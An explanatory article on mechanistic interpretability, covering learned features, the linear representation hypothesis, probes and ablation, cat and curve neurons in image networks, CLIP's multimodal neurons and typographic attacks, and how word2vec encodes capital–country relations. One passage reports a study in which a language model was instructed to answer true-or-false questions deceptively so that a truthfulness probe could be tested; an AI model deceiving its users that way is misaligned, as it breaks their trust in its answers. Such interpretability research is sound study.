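# How neural networks represent concepts: learned features for "cat", "death" and the relation of a city to its country

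## What is a learned feature?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small calculations. It acquires its abilities from examples rather than from written rules. During training, it develops internal patterns of activity, called features, that strengthen or weaken with particular properties of its input. Many features track things that people have words for, such as cats, death or the country a city is in. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for these features and tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs.

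### Neurons, layers and tokens

A neuron is a small calculation that takes in several numbers and puts out one. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then usually applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. The activations of a layer, in order, form a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

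People choose the layout of the network, but training sets the weights in those sums. Training runs a large set of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its results on the task (Thomas, *Building meaning*, 2020). According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

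In older AI programs, programmers wrote the concepts themselves. Thomas gives the example of a variable "cat" that is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else, and counts Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, among these programs. In one set of word vectors that an algorithm derived from Wikipedia, the learned representation of the word "cat" is a list of several hundred numbers that begins −0.241, 0.287, 0.165, and no programmer assigned a meaning to any of them.

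Language models also learn from a simple task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain how this can produce features in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. If distinguishing passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge lowers the prediction error, training pushes the weights towards making that distinction, even though nobody specified it.

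Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, apart from a rescaling that they leave out:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

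Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. Each adds its output to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the vector for the original token plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez and colleagues credit this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

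The entries of the residual stream are not neurons in the strict sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for places where the architecture singles out individual axes, for instance because a nonlinear step acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such step. If we rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would behave identically. We therefore have no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean anything by itself, and researchers look for meaningful directions in the space instead.

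### Concepts are ours, features are the network's

A concept is a category, property or relation as people understand it, such as "cat" or "capital of". A feature belongs to a network. The two can come apart: a network may have no feature for a concept that people find obvious, and it may have features for which people have no word. (Barez and colleagues stretch "concept" to cover nameless units of information as well, though they note that most research deals with the kind people readily understand.)

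Much of the literature often uses "feature" both for what a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it. A "curve feature" may be a curve in a picture or the neuron that responds to curves. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend two terms from philosophy. The vehicle is the internal component that carries information, and the content is the thing in the world that the information concerns. These terms separate the question of which contents a model represents from the question of which vehicles carry them. A third, harder question is what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

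Beckmann and Queloz describe three tests of whether a feature represents a concept such as "cat". The first is sensitivity, which means the feature should become active when cats come up, whatever the wording. The second is specificity, which means the feature should reach its highest values only for cats. If it also does so for hamsters, "pet" would be a better label. The third test is causal. Changing the feature should change the model's behavior related to cats, and a feature can fail this test even if it passes the first two.

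### Four things that "feature" can mean

Even researchers who distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content have not settled on a definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried several without fully committing to any.

One option is to define a feature as a property of the input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input that some layer encodes. The paper calls the direction in which the layer encodes the pattern a "feature vector" and the strength with which the pattern is present a "feature activation". This definition covers patterns of any complexity, but it leaves open where and how the network represents them. The loosest version, which counts any function of the input as a feature, is also too broad. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that "cat", "car" and "cat plus car" are all functions of the input, but while the first two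 look like features, the third looks like a mixture of two features.

A narrower definition counts only the properties that interpretable units respond to. It fits the history of the subject, since researchers first needed the word when they found neurons that responded to curves or dog snouts. But it excludes anything people do not yet understand. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described, and it would be odd to deny that this is a feature merely because it is unfamiliar. Elhage, Hume and colleagues therefore leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also means that whether something is a feature depends on a larger network that may not exist.

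In practice, researchers most often define a feature as a direction in activation space. Directions can be measured, and a single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. But every vector in the space has a direction, so the definition needs a further condition to pick out the directions that represent something. The definition also excludes any concept that a network represents as a curve or some other shape.

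Finally, a feature may be a unit with which the model computes. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers apply the word to neurons, to directions and to the nodes of circuits, which are subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can intervene on all of these. The causal requirement excludes even patterns that correlate perfectly with cats if nothing later in the network depends on them. It also requires more work, because a pattern is only a candidate until someone tests it by intervention.

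Williams and colleagues doubt that the dispute needs a single answer. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one, and different ways of dividing up a network may likewise suit different purposes. A workable compromise is to define a feature as a pattern inside a network, learned in training, whose strength tracks some property of the input. It usually takes the form of a direction, and researchers have to establish its causal role case by case.

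### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions is one half of a larger claim, the linear representation hypothesis. The other half is that their contributions add up. For an input x, the activation vector h(x) is approximately a sum of strength times direction:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a vector that stays the same for every input. Each α is a number that depends on the input and gives the strength of that feature. The strong version of the hypothesis is that all concepts take this form, and the weak version is that only some do. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a general law, because researchers have found exceptions.

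"Linear" describes only the step from feature strengths to activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that the step from the input to the strengths can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Recognizing cats in photographs requires this step to be nonlinear.

A small example shows how the formula works. Suppose that the residual stream had only three dimensions, and that training had produced these two directions, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other:

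cat: c = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3)

indoors: d = (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3)

The model processes a sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa. "Cat" has strength 6 and "indoors" has strength 3, so the activation is

h = 6c + 3d = (4, 4, 2) + (−2, 1, 2) = (2, 5, 4).

Someone who sees only (2, 5, 4) can recover both strengths with dot products, that is, by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

h · c = (2×2 + 5×2 + 4×1) / 3 = 18/3 = 6

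h · d = (2×(−2) + 5×1 + 4×2) / 3 = 9/3 = 3

The individual entries are far less informative. A cat outdoors would give (4, 4, 2) and an empty room would give (−2, 1, 2). The third entry is 2 in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

The readings are exact because the directions are at right angles, and three dimensions have room for only three such directions. Networks appear to store many more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference. If the dot product of c and d were 0.1 instead of 0, the reading for "cat" would be 6.3.

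Researchers use "linear representation" to mean different things. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions at least three. The definition that Barez and colleagues give says that activations are sums of directions, that a dot product measures the strength of a feature, and that adding a direction changes what the model does. These claims are separable, because a dot product can measure a feature's strength even when adding the feature's direction doesn't change what the model does.

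### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers have standard tools for studying both sides of that gap. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. To build one for "cat", researchers collect and label activations from sentences with and without cats, then fit a vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the sentences with cats. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable. Ablation removes a neuron's or a feature's activity to see what changes in the output. For a direction of length 1, it subtracts the direction multiplied by its reading, so ablating "cat" in the example turns (2, 5, 4) into (2, 5, 4) − 6c = (−2, 1, 2), the activation for the empty room. Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs. Adding 3d to the activation for the sleeping cat gives (0, 6, 6), where the "cat" reading is still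 6 and the "indoors" reading has doubled.

Suppose the next layer has a single neuron whose weights equal d. Its output for the cat on the sofa is 3, and it is still 3 after we ablate "cat". A probe could detect the "cat" feature in this toy model every time, even though the feature would have no effect on what the model did.

Real probes can also be misleading in other ways. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and that a complex enough probe can fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels proves little.

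In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether small transformers trained to close nested brackets use the information that probes can decode from them. Probes could decode the nesting depth at each point from the residual stream, but ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link.

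That result comes from two-layer networks. Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues, however, indicated that the decodable directions do help compute where attention should go. An ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a network doesn't use the ablated information, because the network may also hold that information elsewhere or reach the same answer in another way.

In a much larger model, features that mattered only to a probe still affected the answers, but less than features that mattered to both the probe and the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a truthfulness probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many candidate features, and ranked the features once by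 how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's own features therefore had some effect, but its weights were a poor guide to which features drove the answer. The flips did not make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true.

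## How does an image network come to recognise a cat?

Researchers studied what individual neurons respond to in image networks before they did so in large language models. An image network starts from a grid of pixel values. A cat can appear anywhere in that grid, at any size and angle, so a program can't recognise one by checking a fixed set of pixels. Some part of the network between the input and the output has to respond to cats despite this variation.

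### A cat neuron from unlabeled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a neuron could learn to detect faces or cats without labels marking which images contained them. They trained a network for three days on 1,000 computers, using one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

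The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. For each image x, training reduced this sum at each stage of the network:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The first term is the error in the reproduction. The weights W₁ turn the image into activations, and the weights W₂ turn the activations back into an image. The second term penalizes activity. Hⱼ adds up the squared activations of a small neighborhood of neurons, ε is a small constant, and λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the penalty.

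The square root lowers the penalty when neurons that are active together share a neighborhood. For two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, the penalty (ignoring ε and λ) is √(9 + 16) = 5 if they share a neighborhood and 3 + 4 = 7 if they don't. Training therefore tends to put neurons with similar patterns next to each other. A "pooling" unit outputs the 5 regardless of which neurons in the neighborhood produced it, so its output changes little when the pattern shifts slightly. The network repeated this arrangement three times, which gave it nine layers and about a billion weights.

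To measure how selectively each neuron responded to cats, Le and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They found each neuron's lowest and highest activation and tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds in between. At each threshold, they classified the pictures with higher activation as cats and measured the accuracy. A neuron's score was its accuracy at the best threshold. They reported the score of the best neuron in the network, and did the same for human faces and bodies.

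| | Always answering "no" | Best neuron before training | Best first-layer neuron after training | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.1% | 74.8% |

The cat neuron did detect cats, but fairly weakly. It misclassified about 7,200 of the 28,409 pictures, while always answering "no cat" would have misclassified 10,000. Its score was also inflated, because the same pictures were used to pick the best of many neurons and to score it. The effect was probably small, since the same search through the untrained network reached only 66.0% accuracy.

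A control experiment with faces shows that this kind of selectivity comes from the training images. Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which a separate program detected a face, then trained the network again. The best face neuron's accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the 74% they got by comparing each test picture with the best of 100,000 image patches. They reported no such control for cats, and they used only the face neuron in their tests with shifted, enlarged and rotated pictures.

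So a neuron can become selective for cat faces without anyone labeling a cat. But the neuron's 74.8% accuracy doesn't show which part of a cat's face raises its activation. Le and colleagues also didn't ablate the neuron, so their experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the network used it. The learned weights were useful as a whole, though. When Le and colleagues then trained the network with labels on about 22,000 ImageNet categories, it reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the same network trained from random weights.

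### Feature visualization

Le and colleagues also computed the image that would excite the cat neuron most, and took the result as confirmation that the network had learned the concept of a cat face. This technique is known as feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain how to do it well. The process starts from an image of random noise. A program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation a(x), changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

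x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. Each step changes the image but not the network's weights. Most of the pictures in the article took 2,560 steps.

An image optimized to activate a neuron shows what the neuron responds to more clearly than photographs that activate it, because photographs also contain irrelevant material. If the photographs all show a dog on a lawn, the neuron might be responding to the dog or to the grass. An optimized image contains grass only if grass raised the activation.

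Without constraints, this procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. To prevent this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excited the neuron after these changes could build up. Other researchers have used a second network, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

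Another problem is that a single optimized image may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. The image optimized for one neuron had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once and added a term that pushed them to differ, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Real photographs that excited the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur.

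Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered networks so that feature visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks behaved on natural images. They also found that ordinary, unaltered networks process optimized images very differently from photographs, and proved that the method is reliable only for an extremely small set of functions, which does not include general black-box networks. A feature visualization is therefore best treated as a guess about what a neuron does, which needs checking against real images and the network's weights.

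### From edges to an animal's head

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to work out how each layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, builds its features from those of the layer before. They checked their guesses against the network's weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Each type of neuron therefore produces a map of where its pattern occurs.

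*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons in those layers into families. Most first-layer neurons respond to color contrasts or to edges at a particular angle and position. Some second-layer neurons combine an edge detector with its reverse, so they respond whichever side of the edge is darker. The third layer has detectors for lines and tiny curves, built from short pieces of edge. The fourth has detectors for larger curves, small circles (which can be eyes), and textures that are precursors of fur. The fifth has neurons for fur that parts in a particular direction and for very small, crude heads.

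The curve detectors show most clearly how to read this assembly from the weights. The connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, and the weights around them are small or negative. The later detector multiplies the early detector's map by this grid and adds up the results, so the total is high only when small pieces of curve appear at each point along a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

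Olah and colleagues had other reasons to think that these neurons detect curves. Artificial drawings of curves excited them at the expected angles, and straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron became less active and the neuron for the next orientation became more active. Most convincingly, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. They still couldn't explain the role of many smaller weights.

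*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) points out that InceptionV1 learned only to sort images into categories that have little to do with curves. Curve detectors presumably developed because they help with that task. The same reasoning explains why the best-documented animal in InceptionV1 is the dog. ImageNet has about a hundred dog categories, and the network has many neurons for telling them apart.

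A circuit that spans four layers detects a dog's head. Olah and colleagues found that it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway combines features such as fur, eyes and snout, and at each step the two inhibit each other through negative weights. A later neuron takes positive input from both, so it responds to a head facing either way.

A simplified calculation shows why this arrangement is useful. Let l be the evidence for a head facing left and r the evidence for one facing right:

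left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

head = left + right

A clear head facing left might give l = 5 and r = 1, so head = 4. A jumble of fur, eyes and snouts might give l = 3 and r = 3, so head = 0. Adding l and r would have given 6 in both cases. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more sophisticated solution.

This is evidence of a mechanism, which a single neuron's accuracy score cannot provide. The evidence is less complete for heads than for curves, because other connections bypass the left and right pathways and *Zoom In* did not test its account by editing the weights of the head circuit.

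A neuron can look like a cat detector without being one. When researchers automatically matched neurons to labeled objects, one fifth-layer neuron correlated most strongly with cats. When Olah and colleagues examined it, it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Such a neuron could score fairly well on the test that Le and colleagues used, since most cat faces have whiskers and most random photographs do not. "Cat" would be the wrong label for it, though it may still be useful in a network that combines whiskers with other evidence.

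### Photographs, drawings and words

The animal detectors in InceptionV1 respond to what animals look like. People can also connect a photograph of a cat with a cartoon cat and the written word "cat", though the three look very different. In 2005, the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons that make such connections, based on recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other names. Quiroga later called these neurons "concept cells".

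Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP has separate parts for images and text, and they studied the image part, which receives words only as shapes in a picture. One of its neurons responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, they showed that a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

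Captions may explain the difference. A network can sort photographs into ImageNet categories by appearance alone, but people write captions about celebrities, holidays, moods and places. To match images with such captions, CLIP's image part needs features for those topics. Goh and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 neurons from its final convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% responsive to several unrelated things and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the interpretable share of the whole layer could be anywhere from 64% to 88%, and it depends on the researchers' judgment of what counts as interpretable.

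The researchers tested the Donald Trump neuron more carefully. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories. Of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. This method shows well what a high activation means, but it can miss relevant images that don't activate the neuron, because they are lost among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

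The weaker responses are one reason Goh and colleagues were wary of the term "concept neuron". A neuron for Barack Obama also responds to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to pictures of breakfast. The researchers preferred to compare these neurons to topics. Each responds most strongly to one person or theme, and more weakly to whatever tends to appear alongside it. Some of these associations are ugly. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary accompanying the paper, mentions a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism.

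These neurons in CLIP resemble neurons in the brain in what they respond to. Neither the recordings from patients nor the work on CLIP shows that CLIP and the brain compute these responses in the same way.

### When the label beats the picture

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on a picture might change how the network classifies the picture. Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They added a word to each photograph at eight fixed positions, then used a simple classifier on top of CLIP's activations to choose a category. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's top choice to the target category.

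| Text on the photograph | Intended category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

When the word "meow" covered about 8% of the pixels, the network classified nearly half of the photographs as Siamese cats, even though "meow" isn't the name of the category. Adding the word "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua made the network classify it as pizza with a probability of 83.7%, while the probability of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%.

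Goh and colleagues found the "meow" attack by looking for neurons sensitive to particular kinds of text, so its success suggests that those neurons affect the network's answer. The attack is a less precise test than changing one neuron directly, because a written word changes the activations of many neurons at once.

People have a milder form of the same problem. In the Stroop effect, they take longer to name the color of ink when it spells the name of a different color. Goh and colleagues tested CLIP on naming the ink color in such pictures, and its error rate was very high. Unlike people, CLIP cannot take more time over a harder picture to get the answer right.

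A cat feature that responds across formats groups photographs, drawings and words that share almost no pixels, but a high activation then does not necessarily show that there is a cat in the picture.

### Recognition without a dedicated neuron

Even in CLIP, most of the people the model recognizes have no neuron of their own. Combinations of neurons, often related in meaning, represent them instead. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps represent Mike Pence. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighborhood, but OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. The city also did not divide neatly into neurons for things like "California" and "city". The researchers suspected that the information lay along some other direction in activation space, or in a more complicated shape.

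One neuron in InceptionV1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, so it would be misleading to call it a cat neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that many random combinations of neurons also seemed to have a meaning, though less often than single neurons did. When they added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, the resulting visualization showed a black-and-white mosaic.

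Gorton (2024) has since re-examined the first five layers of InceptionV1 using sparse autoencoders, which researchers had used to extract interpretable features from language models. For the fourth and fifth layers, Gorton's default setting allowed eight times as many candidate features as neurons.

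## How do word vectors capture which city belongs to which country?

A relation such as "capital of" connects two things, unlike a cat detector, which responds to one kind of thing. In 2013, researchers at Google used a program called word2vec to train simple networks on text alone. The program learns a word vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers reported that the networks represent many relations as directions. For example, the step from the vector for "France" to the vector for "Paris" was roughly the same as the step from "Italy" to "Rome".

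### Learning vectors from nearby words

Word2vec comes in two versions. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. Most of the theory in this section concerns skip-gram.

Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word: a word vector w, for when the word is in the middle, and a context vector c, for when it is a neighbor. Both start as random numbers. Training then repeats four steps across the whole text:

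1. Take a word, such as "Paris", and one of the words near it, such as "mayor".
2. Compute the model's probability that this pair comes from real text, σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c)).
3. Draw k random words and compute the same probability for "Paris" with each of them.
4. Adjust the vectors slightly to raise the probability for the real pair and lower it for the random ones.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced this procedure, which they called negative sampling. It avoids computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every step. The adjustment to the word vector is

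w ← w + η [ (1 − σ(w · c)) c − Σ σ(w · n) n ]

Here η is the step size, and the sum runs over the context vectors n of the random words. If η is 0.1 and w · c is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the real pair adds 0.05c to w. If w · c is 3, the probability is 0.95 and the pair adds only about 0.005c. The context vectors change in the same way.

"Paris" and "Rome" end up close together because both occur near words like "mayor", so training pulls both towards the same context vectors.

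Mikolov and colleagues point out that training on "France" near "Paris" helps the model much more than training on "France" near "the", since nearly every word occurs near "the". They therefore dropped each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. If "the" made up 5% of the text, this would drop 98.6% of its occurrences. In one comparison, dropping words this way reduced training time from 38 minutes to 14 and left accuracy on analogies about the same.

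### Paris − France + Italy

The analogies in that comparison came from a test that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, had created. The most famous word2vec analogy is king − man + woman ≈ queen, but Mikolov and colleagues also give one about capitals, Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome. The arithmetic is easy to follow with four invented vectors:

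France = (0, 2, 4, 1)

Paris = (3, 0, 4, 1)

Italy = (0, 2, 1, 4)

Rome = (3, 0, 1, 4)

Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris gives the offset (3, −2, 0, 0). Adding this offset to the vector for Italy gives (3, 0, 1, 4), the vector for Rome.

With real vectors, the result never exactly matches a word's vector, so the method picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the example, the similarity is 1.00 for Rome, 0.73 for Italy, 0.65 for Paris and 0.34 for France. Mikolov and colleagues also excluded the three input words as answers, which makes no difference in this example but turned out to matter a great deal with real vectors.

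The test has 8,869 "semantic" questions, about subjects such as capitals, currencies and family members, and 10,675 "syntactic" questions about grammar, such as "big" to "bigger". Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so synonyms count as mistakes. Random guessing would score close to zero, because the vocabulary contains at least tens of thousands of words.

Mikolov and colleagues compared four kinds of network on the same training text, all with vectors of 640 numbers:

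| Network | Semantic questions | Syntactic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward language model | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

A larger skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word, was trained on 6 billion words of news text with no labels marking which cities were capitals. It correctly answered 66.1% of the semantic questions and 65.1% of the syntactic ones.

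The wrong answers were often related to the right ones. Given Japan and sushi as the example, one model answered "bratwurst" for Germany but "tapas", which are Spanish, for France. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets from ten example pairs instead of using a single pair, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. We would expect this if each pair's offset combines a shared direction with differences specific to that pair.

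### A table of how often words occur together

The training procedure contains nothing about countries or capitals, so the pattern has to come from how the words occur in text. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling is trying to reproduce. Write #(w,c) for the number of times a word and a context word occur together, #(w) and #(c) for their separate counts, and |D| for the total number of pairs. If x stands for w · c, the part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

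#(w,c) log σ(x) + k · (#(w) #(c) / |D|) · log σ(−x)

The first term rewards a high probability for the real occurrences. The second rewards a low probability when the same pair turns up among the random draws, which happens on average k · #(w) #(c) / |D| times. At the best value of x, the derivative is zero:

#(w,c) σ(−x) = k · (#(w) #(c) / |D|) · σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, this gives

w · c = log [ #(w,c) |D| / (#(w) #(c)) ] − log k

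The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. It measures how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "Paris" as the middle word in 1,000 of them and "mayor" as the context word in 2,000. The two words would occur together by chance in 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. If they occur together in 16, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8.

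Word2vec therefore compresses a huge table, with one row per word and one column per context word, into short vectors whose dot products approximate the entries, though it never builds the table.

This also explains why subtraction and addition make sense. The entries of the four invented vectors are logarithms, to base 2, of such ratios. They stand for the context words "mayor", "border", "French" and "Italian":

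| | mayor | border | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Paris | 8 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Italy | 1 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Paris × Italy / France | 8 | 1 | 2 | 16 |

Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, and subtracting logarithms divides them. Dividing the ratios for "Paris" by those for "France" cancels what the two words share through being French. It leaves the differences between a capital's neighboring words and a country's, such as more mentions of mayors and fewer of borders. Multiplying by the ratios for "Italy" then gives the neighbors expected for "Rome". Simple sums work for a similar reason. In one of Mikolov and colleagues' models, the word closest to "Vietnam" + "capital" was "Hanoi", because a word scores highly when its usual neighbors are likely to appear near both of the words being added.

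Levy and Goldberg's formula holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, and in practice they are far too short. Their English Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion entries. With five random words per real pair, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible value of the objective by 39%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7%. The errors are smaller for frequent pairs, because training gives those pairs more weight. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this weighting explains why skip-gram beat a standard, unweighted compression on analogies.

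### Why changing one attribute gives the same offset

In the invented table, every country differs from its capital in exactly the same way. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an account of why real text would come close to this. They describe each word by a list of d attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine, each with the value +1 or −1. They then assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. If M(i,a) is the ratio between how often words i and a occur together and how often they would by chance, this assumption means that

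M(i,a) = P₁(i,a) × P₂(i,a) × … × P_d(i,a)

Each attribute's factor depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. In the simplest case, the factor is 1 + s if the values match and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength.

Now take two words, i and j, that differ only in the first attribute, with i having the value +1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and subtracting one sum from the other cancels every term except the first:

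log M(i,a) − log M(j,a) = log P₁(i,a) − log P₁(j,a)

The right-hand side depends on the context word a, but not on the attributes that i and j share. With s = 0.5, it is log(1.5/0.5) = 1.1 for context words with the value +1, and −1.1 for all others. It is therefore the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman".

The last step uses Levy and Goldberg's formula. If dot products reproduce these logarithms, subtracting one word vector in a pair from the other cancels the constant log k and leaves an offset whose dot product with any given context vector is the same for every pair. If the context vectors cover every dimension of the space, only one vector can have all those dot products, so the offset must be identical for every pair.

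For capitals, one attribute would be whether the word names a capital or a country. Another would be the country involved, which has many possible values instead of two. Korchinski and colleagues say that the model extends easily to attributes with more than two values.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) had given a condition on word co-occurrence under which analogies hold exactly, but its proof assumed that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly. Korchinski and colleagues wanted to explain analogies in short vectors too. They started from four observations, mostly from earlier work, and checked them against a table for the 10,000-word vocabulary they took from Wikipedia.

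The first concerns the table's eigenvectors, which here are patterns of scores across all the words. The table is a weighted sum of these patterns. Analogies begin to work with vectors built from only the few patterns with the largest weights. In the model, this is because each of the strongest patterns records the value of one attribute for every word.

Second, accuracy rises as the vectors include more patterns, then levels off. In the model, it levels off once the vectors cover all the attributes.

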